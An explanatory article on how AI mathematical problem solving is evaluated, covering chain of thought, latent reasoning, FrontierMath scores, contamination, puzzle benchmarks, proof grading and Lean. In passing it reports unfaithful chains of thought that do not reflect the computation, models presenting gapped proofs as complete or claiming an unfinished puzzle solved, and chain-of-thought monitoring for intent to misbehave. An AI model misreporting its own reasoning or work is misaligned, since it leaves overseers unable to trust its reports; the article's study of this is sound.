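# Mathematical problem solving by AI without legible reasoning: how it is interpreted and how progress is measured

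## How a model can solve a problem without showing its work

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve school exercises, competition problems and some open research questions in mathematics. A pupil usually leaves written working that a teacher can check, but a language model may give only an answer, or may add text that does not match the computation that produced it. People who test these models then have to decide whether a correct answer came from a general method or a remembered solution. Their decision affects how they interpret a single result and measure progress between models.

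The example throughout is a problem from GSM8k-Aug, a collection of arithmetic word problems. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The crosswords take 3 × 10 = 30 minutes and the sudokus take 8 × 5 = 40 minutes, so the total is 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used GSM8k-Aug in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* to study models that work through problems in numbers instead of words.

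### From question to answer

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The network converts each token of the question into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each token's position, every layer combines information from that position and earlier ones to compute a new list. Researchers call the numbers in these new lists activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A single run from the input to the next token is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again.

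A model uses the same number of layers in every forward pass, whether the question is easy or hard. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12. Each layer needs the output of the layer below, so one pass allows 12 rounds of computation in sequence, although each round can include many computations in parallel. Researchers use "depth" to mean how far a model can get in one step, according to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Carmen's problem needs little depth because neither multiplication depends on the other, so a network can do both at once and then add the results. A problem with forty steps, each using the result of the one before, may need more rounds than the network has.

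Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Activations move up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a high layer back down to a low one. If a 12-layer network arrives at 30 only in layer 10, just two layers are left to use it. If the model writes "30", the number re-enters at the bottom as input, and all 12 layers of the next pass can use it. The text written before the answer thus acts as working memory, and is called the chain of thought (CoT).

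If each number and sign is one token, the three equations for Carmen's problem take 15 tokens. Writing them out increases the longest path to the first token of the answer from 12 layers to 16 × 12 = 192. This is an upper limit, and a model may not make good use of all of it.

In practice, writing out the reasoning does improve accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers introduced the technique in 2022 by putting hand-written worked examples into the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also improved results on many problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar gap on GSM8k-Aug with two small models. GPT-2 Small got 16.8% of the problems right when it answered at once and 41.6% with a chain of thought, and Llama-3.2-1B went from 30.1% to 59.4%.

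Some of that gap could come from training, because only the models that wrote chains of thought had learned from worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also trained models that could answer with or without a chain of thought after learning from identical data. Writing out the steps still raised these models' scores on GSM8k-Aug by 9 to 30 percentage points. So the writing itself improves performance, at least for small models on this kind of arithmetic.

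Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought without any special prompt.

### Four ways for the working to be missing

Saying that an AI system "thinks silently" can mean four different things. The table shows what each would look like for Carmen's problem.

| Situation | Where the 30 and the 40 are | What an outside evaluator sees |
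|---|---|---|
| No working written | In the activations of a forward pass, or nowhere if the model recalled or guessed the total | "70" |
| Latent reasoning | In activations that go back into the network as input | "70", plus numbers to decode if the evaluator has access to the network |
| Garbled or unfaithful working | Possibly in the text, possibly only in the activations | "70" after text that is unreadable, or that reads well but does not reflect the computation |
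| Withheld working | In text that the developer keeps | "70" with a summary, or "70" alone |

A model may write out steps even when asked for only the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared two ways of preventing this on 29 models whose weights anyone can download. In the first, the researchers simply asked for the final answer. In the second, they wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and, on mathematics questions, stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. A model's no-CoT accuracy is the share of problems it gets right when it must answer at once. A correct "70" under the stricter method shows that the model did not need written steps for this problem, but not whether the network multiplied and added or had seen the problem before.

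In latent reasoning, the network makes extra passes without writing words between them. Coconut, one of the two designs that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, feeds the last layer's activations back in as the next input. Results can therefore pass from the last layer to the first without becoming text, which an ordinary transformer does not allow. For Carmen's problem, the researchers looked up which vocabulary tokens each of these internal states most resembled. The best match was 30 at one early state, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last, with non-numeric tokens in between. They caution that finding the numbers there does not prove the model used them.

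People disagree about how far any leading commercial model works this way. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra would make less of the model's thinking visible. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token, and wrote that part of the reasoning would not be in natural language.

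*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can run without an interpretable intermediate step such as text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If his figure is right and refers to opaque serial depth, Astra can do at most about twice as much sequential computation between written tokens as GPT-4 could. A network that fed its activations back to itself through an entire long document could do far more.

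Readers can recognize garbled working, which might be a run of fragments and stray symbols where they can't find the 30 or the 40, even though the model may still use the text. They can't identify unfaithful working just by reading it, because it can look perfect. For example, a model might write three correct equations ending in 70 when it had already arrived at 70 before writing the first. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful working in frontier models on standard benchmarks, without trick questions or planted hints.

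When a model's working is withheld, the cause is the developer's policy, not the network's design. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but by default the newest models return an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning attached. On several of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, users also cannot turn thinking off, so outsiders cannot use that setting to test how those models perform without it.

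OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and a count of the hidden tokens. In its sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. The count shows an evaluator how much reasoning the model wrote, but not how good it was. Google also offers summaries of its models' raw thoughts. The open-weight gpt-oss is an exception, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run the model can pass on the full text.

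These situations can overlap. A withheld chain of thought may itself be garbled, and a summary by another model could read smoothly all the same. Even a celebrated result can reach the public in edited form. After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released what it called a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought. Two human experts had produced it with the help of another OpenAI model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

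### Three questions about a correct answer

An evaluator who sees the answer "70" can ask whether it is right, whether the argument for it is valid, and what computation produced it. Even in a problem this small, answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If the written working is 3 × 10 = 35, 8 × 5 = 35, 35 + 35 = 70, the answer is right but the argument is invalid. If the working is flawless but the problem was in the model's training data and the model reproduced a stored total, the argument is valid but doesn't show how the model got the answer.

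Final-answer benchmarks score only whether the answer is correct, so grading them takes only an answer key. They work in all four situations because each ends with a visible answer, "70".

Checking validity requires a written argument, not just an answer such as "70". Human graders can check the steps, or a computer can check them line by line if the model has written a formal proof in a language such as Lean. Evidence about the written steps or proof, and not just the answer, is process-level evidence. It does not require access to the chain of thought, because a proof can be checked without knowing how the model found it.

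The computation that produced the answer is the hardest thing to establish. Researchers can get the most direct evidence, called mechanistic evidence, by reading or altering a network's activations or weights, but outsiders rarely have that access to the leading commercial models. Behaviour provides indirect evidence. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the total changes from 70 to 80, and a model that had merely stored "70" will get it wrong. An evaluator can also remove the written working, or change a number in the middle of it, and see whether the answer changes. Theoretical results can also show limits on what a network of a given depth could have computed in one pass. Such evidence can rule out some explanations, but it seldom leaves only one. For example, a network that adds digit by digit and a network that combines a rough estimate with the correct last digit would both answer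 80.

People can trust a theorem with a checked proof without knowing how the model found it. How a model reached an answer matters when someone wants to draw conclusions about other problems. A model that matches the wording to a familiar problem may fail on new numbers and new puzzles that a model that multiplies and adds should handle. Memorised answers also inflate scores. Farajtabar (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, complained that tests on established mathematics and coding benchmarks often suffer from contamination, which means that the training data contain test problems or close copies, and that these tests give no insight into the reasoning behind the answers.

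The other reason is oversight. Korbak and colleagues want automated monitors to read chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing from tasks where it merely tends to write. When a task requires writing, at least some of the relevant computation has to pass through the text, but when the model could have managed without it, harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the model doesn't intend to misbehave. Knowing how much mathematics a model can do without writing gives a rough idea of which tasks require it.

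### Whether to call it reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether to call this "reasoning". Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to treating the text before an answer as a series of thoughts. Subbarao Kambhampati hypothesizes, as he told Quanta Magazine, that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the intermediate text makes a useful retrieval more likely whether or not it makes sense as an argument. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, likewise hold that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

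Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons "like a human would". An Apple paper found that models' accuracy collapsed completely once puzzles passed a certain complexity, which Bubeck attributes to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute grants that an opaque tool can be useful, as AlphaFold is for predicting protein structures, but she wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason so that people can trust them when answers are difficult to check.

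The unit distance proof is strong evidence that these models can do serious mathematics. Kambhampati, who called these "wondrous times", does not deny that they can, but he disputes the explanation of how they do it. A correct proof does not settle that dispute, because a model could find one whether or not its chain of thought records how.

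## Final-answer benchmarks

Final-answer benchmarks need only an answer key, so evaluators can use them even when a model's steps are hidden. One of the hardest is FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the leading models scored so high on older benchmarks such as GSM8K that their scores barely differed. The first 300 problems came in three tiers, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 is at advanced graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems doctoral students meet early on. At first, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the 300 problems.

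Epoch AI added Tier 4 to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the tier's 50 problems. Each spent a few weeks on a research project in their own field, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch AI thought that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason and run Python code, up to a limit of one million tokens. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

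### Tier 4 from 2025 to 2026

The best score when Tier 4 launched was about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%.

| System | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
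| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The o4-mini figure, from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, is three problems out of 48, because Epoch AI publishes two of the 50 problems and excludes them from the score. The corrected version has 43 problems, again with two public, so 97.6% is 40 out of 41. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%. Astra also solved the only problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that each problem had been solved by at least one AI. This is a weaker condition than one model solving all of them in one run.

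Some of the rise from 48% to 83% may come from corrections to the benchmark, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the share had reached 42% across all tiers, and in Tier 4 Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. A faulty grader had already led to some re-grading in January, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

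The conditions also differ between rows. Google's AI co-mathematician can call a model many times, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports no limit on calls or tokens. Epoch AI typed in the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. Extra attempts also increase the number of problems solved. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems on the easier tiers, although its average accuracy was about 25%.

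A developer's reported score can obscure differences in how a model was tested. OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for o3-mini, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, while Epoch AI measured 11%. A comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggested that the higher score might reflect extra computing, tools or a vote among many attempts.

### Guessing

Random guessing is right a quarter of the time on a question with four choices. If the answer is a three-digit integer, there are 900 possibilities, and a guess is right about 0.1% of the time.

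Suppose a model can solve one problem in ten and guesses on the rest. On 1,000 four-choice questions, it will solve 100 and guess another 225 correctly, so only 31% of its correct answers come from solving the problem. On 1,000 questions with three-digit answers, it will solve 100 and guess about one correctly, so 99% of its correct answers come from solving the problem.

Few guesses are completely blind, though. Carmen's times are all multiples of 5, so a model that narrowed the total to between 50 and 100 would have only 11 candidates and would guess 70 about 9% of the time. FrontierMath's creators tried to prevent such lucky guesses with "guessproofness" constraints. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions whether this is enough for a hard answer-only test to measure reasoning, because memorization, pattern-matching and heuristic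 shortcuts can also lead to an answer that nobody could guess blindly.

### Right answers without a sound argument

Cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct. The same trick gives 3/4 for 36/64, which actually equals 9/16. Someone who used the trick would pass a test that contained only the first fraction.

An unproved pattern is harder to dismiss. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines cut the disc into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces for 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. A model that notices the doubling up to four points will correctly predict 16 for five without having proved anything. Continuing the pattern would give 32 for six points, but the true maximum is 31.

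Models have earned points on Tier 4 in a similar way. Together they had solved only three of its problems at launch, and henry reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. On another problem, GPT-5.4 Pro used a 2011 preprint as a shortcut, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

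Mathematicians also compute small cases, guess a formula and look for useful papers, so none of this is cheating. But they then have to prove the formula, while an answer-only test gives full marks without a proof. Both kinds of solution would have scored one point, so Pantone could tell them apart only by reading them.

### Contamination

A model may also give the right answer because the training data contained it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) follows the mathematician Terence Tao in treating this contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it.

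Evaluators can check whether a model is relying on memorized answers by writing new problems, rewording old ones or changing the numbers. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored clearly lower on it than on GSM8K, while the best models' scores hardly changed. The same year, Apple researchers released GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the question. The models in both studies are long out of date.

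If a model's accuracy drops after the numbers in a problem are changed, the drop is evidence of memorized answers only if the new numbers are no harder to calculate with. For example, if a problem changes from Carmen solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each to 37 crosswords at 17 minutes each, a model could fail just because 37 × 17 is harder than 3 × 10.

Yearly competitions provide new problems that benchmark makers don't have to write themselves. Farajtabar and five colleagues at Apple compared models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests it was easier, but the models did worse. The researchers thought the 2024 problems might have leaked into the training data.

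FrontierMath has a contamination problem of its own, because OpenAI paid for it and can see many of the problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the controversy when this became known after o3's high score. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. For Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those held back, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of those held back. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

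Leaked answers could explain even less of Astra's score. The corrections removed seven problems, so if Epoch AI kept the same division, at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain. Astra missed one problem overall, so it solved at least 12 whose solutions OpenAI did not have. This rules out simple copying from the benchmark as the main explanation, but it doesn't show how much Astra drew on similar published work.

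### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Puzzles offer another way to avoid contamination, because an evaluator can make them longer without changing the rules. Farajtabar and colleagues used four in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

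The answer to each Tower of Hanoi puzzle is the full list of moves, and a simulator checks every one, because asking only where the disks end up would be far too easy. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to resist contamination, the small model Qwen3-4B attempted the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. Its answer included an illegal move at step 23 and continued to step 63, where it stated that all the disks were on the target peg.

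The Apple researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other reasoning models, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, versions of the same models without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point the models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

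*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three. The objection was correct, and Apple dropped these puzzles from a revised version. But the models had mostly started failing at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

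Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. Some models did stop early with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", but by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the collapse came well before that. Apple's revised paper adds that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models had not run out of space when they made it.

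Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can reason through the steps. That may be true, but the result still distinguishes knowing a method from carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake.

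Small errors could cause much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will finish five disks 73% of the time (0.99³¹), eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Accuracy drops abruptly even though the model does the same thing at every size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern-matching and a gradual one as a sign of genuine algorithmic reasoning, but the paper also gives the formula for this calculation, which undermines the test.

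Random slips don't explain all the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that errors in Checker Jumping are concentrated in a few hard steps. GPT-5.2 got some of these steps wrong more than half the time, and the hard steps differed between models.

### Later models on the same puzzles

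Sébastien Bubeck's explanation, that the collapse was a quirk of now-obsolete models, fits only part of the later evidence. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit for DeepSeek V3.1. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers supplied the algorithm and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy again collapsed as more moves were required.

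On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. When Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, the two strongest maintained their performance on River Crossing, but performance still dropped sharply on other puzzles.

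Models can solve much longer puzzles when the work is split up. In the Apple study, models failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave GPT-5.2 the strategy, ran it step by step, had it look several moves ahead, and settled disagreements between its attempts by vote. It then solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, 80% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided the work similarly to complete more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Both results are for a model plus a program that organizes its work, so they don't show that the model could do the same in one go.

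Tools have an even larger effect. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a different task, circuit problems of adjustable depth. At depth 127, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus each solved 3 out of 100 problems without tools. When they could run code, Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Opus solved 49.

How much this matters depends on what the puzzles are meant to measure. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treated Apple's result as a serious failure, given that Herbert Simon had solved the same puzzle with AI in 1957, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Sean Goedecke objected early on that such puzzles test whether a model will follow an algorithm more than whether it can reason mathematically. His objection looks stronger now that frontier models solve nearly all Tier 4 problems but still make mistakes in long mechanical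 tasks when they work without tools.

### What an answer-only score supports

An answer-only score is evidence about performance on similar problems under similar conditions. Astra's 97.6% means it can usually answer research-level questions with short, checkable answers when it can run Python and use up to a million tokens. Someone with such a question can rely on this without knowing whether Astra found a proof, a pattern or a useful paper. Astra's true success rate is still uncertain, because the score is based on only 41 problems. If these were a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 87% to 99.9%.

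Other kinds of mathematics need their own tests. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set its FrontierMath record in 2025, Epoch AI credited it with deep background knowledge and precise computation in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, but did not see it solve olympiad problems that needed more creativity or more intricate proofs. Astra is far stronger, but its score also depends heavily on the task. Adamczewski and Bloom gave it 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required a machine-checked proof or disproof instead of an answer. It solved two, and the four other AIs they tested solved none.

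## Graded proofs, machine-checked proofs and new theorems

FrontierMath gives full marks for a correct answer, however the model found it. Mathematical olympiads instead require written proofs, and a correct answer without an argument earns very little.

### How people grade a proof

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42. Graders follow a marking scheme, which lists the steps of a complete proof and the points for each.

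A suitable problem would be to prove that the lines between six points on the edge of the disc cut it into at most 31 pieces. The proof starts with the uncut disc and adds the lines one at a time. As long as no three lines meet at one point inside the disc, each new line adds one piece, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses. Six points give 15 lines. Every choice of four points gives exactly one crossing, so there are also 15 crossings, and the total is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. A marking scheme might give one point for the number 31, three for showing what each new line adds and three for counting the lines and crossings. A contestant who guessed 31 from a pattern would get 1 out of 7.

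*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) applied this kind of grading to 11 reasoning models. The researchers used the 2025 USAMO problems soon after the contest, before solutions could have entered the training data. Each model tried each problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded the proofs. The first models tested averaged less than 5% of the marks, although such models did well on answer-only contests such as the AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added a few days later, got about a quarter of the marks.

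Many of the proofs contained a step that didn't follow, or assumed something that needed proof. Models also tried a few small cases and assumed the pattern always held, or called the crucial step trivial. They still usually presented the proof as complete.

These scores are now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USAMO. Losing one point on a paper lowers its score to 97.6%, so 99.8% must be an average over several attempts, with about one point lost in every twelve papers. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Olympiad proofs, like Tier 4 answers, are now so easy for the best systems that they no longer separate them.

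### AI graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers also use models to grade proofs. Early attempts went badly. *Proof or Bluff?* tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders of the USAMO proofs, and the models awarded up to 20 times as many points as the human graders.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested how closely a better-designed automated grader could match experts. Experts scored 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale of 0 to 7. The researchers then had a strong reasoning model grade each proof several times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined the results. The combined scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

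An error of that size matters a lot for a single proof, where one point can separate a complete argument from one with a gap, but it matters little in a model's average over hundreds of proofs unless the grader is consistently lenient. The grader was more useful for choosing between proofs. When it picked the best of 16 attempts, its choices averaged 4.14 points on the experts' scale. The experts' own choices would have averaged 4.62, while those of a simple grader that only marked proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48.

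Using several AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Two graders that each miss a certain kind of gap 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss it in the same proofs. The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks two or three models to look for flaws in any promising argument and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi (2026) warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that their agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct.

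### Finding the first wrong step

A score out of 7 doesn't show where a proof goes wrong, so researchers also train process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

A step-level checker should reject the first line of the faulty working for Carmen's puzzles (3 × 10 = 35, 8 × 5 = 35, 35 + 35 = 70). The third line is harder to label because it correctly adds two wrong numbers, so it makes sense to look only for the first error.

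In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps of model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect step in each solution. They then trained a model to predict the labels and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% when the choice was made by a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

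Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) scores steps automatically. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step is scored by how often these attempts reach the known answer. Like answer-only tests, this method can reward faulty reasoning, because a model can recover from a bad step, or make a second mistake that cancels the first, and still reach the correct answer.

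*ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests models that check solutions. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems, or recorded that there was none, and a checker has to give the same verdict. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones, so a checker that accepts everything gets zero. Process reward models generally did worse than general-purpose models asked to criticize each step. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored about 72 out of 100, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 88.

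Those models are long out of date, and people now use AI to look for errors in much longer arguments. On November 20, 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, that was meant to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, readers who had run the draft through various AI models were telling Vakil of problems in the argument. Readers can check whether a reported gap is real, but a report that a model found no gap is much weaker evidence because the model may have missed one.

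### A small proof in Lean

A computer can confirm that a proof has no gaps if the proof leaves nothing to interpretation. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies this statement". Even a short argument takes a great many steps in this form, so mathematicians use software to check them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture among formalized results.

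Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing machine-checked proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes its main attraction as Mathlib, a large library of already verified mathematics.

Carmen's problem contains a small theorem: her total is always a multiple of 5, however many puzzles she solves. In Lean, with c crosswords at 10 minutes each and s sudokus at 5, the theorem and its proof look like this:

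```lean
import Mathlib

theorem carmen (c s : ℕ) : ∃ k, 10 * c + 5 * s = 5 * k := by
  use 2 * c + s
  ring
```

The line beginning with `theorem` states that for all natural numbers c and s, there is a number k for which 10c + 5s = 5k. The proof comes after `by`. The instruction `use 2 * c + s` sets k to 2c + s, which leaves 10c + 5s = 5(2c + s) to be proved. The instruction `ring` multiplies out the bracket and confirms that the two sides are equal.

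Lean expands these two instructions into a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the rules of Lean's logic. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model. In Carmen's case c is 3 and s is 8, so k is 14 and the total is 70. If the author had proposed `2 * c` instead, the two sides would differ whenever Carmen solved a sudoku, and Lean would report an error.

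### What people still have to check

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is about the right puzzles. If the author had swapped the two times by mistake, the total would have been 5c + 10s, which is also a multiple of 5. Lean would have accepted a proof of that theorem too, even though it doesn't describe Carmen's afternoon.

In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions for anyone who receives AI-generated Lean code. They have to ask whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

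Buzzard illustrates the danger of a wrong statement with Fermat's Last Theorem. A programmer might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. An expert would spot this error at once, but other statements are far longer. The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to understand its statement take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

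Long machine-checked proofs can be hard to compile. In August 2026, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and Anthropic reports that people supplied only the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof was 13 million lines long. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

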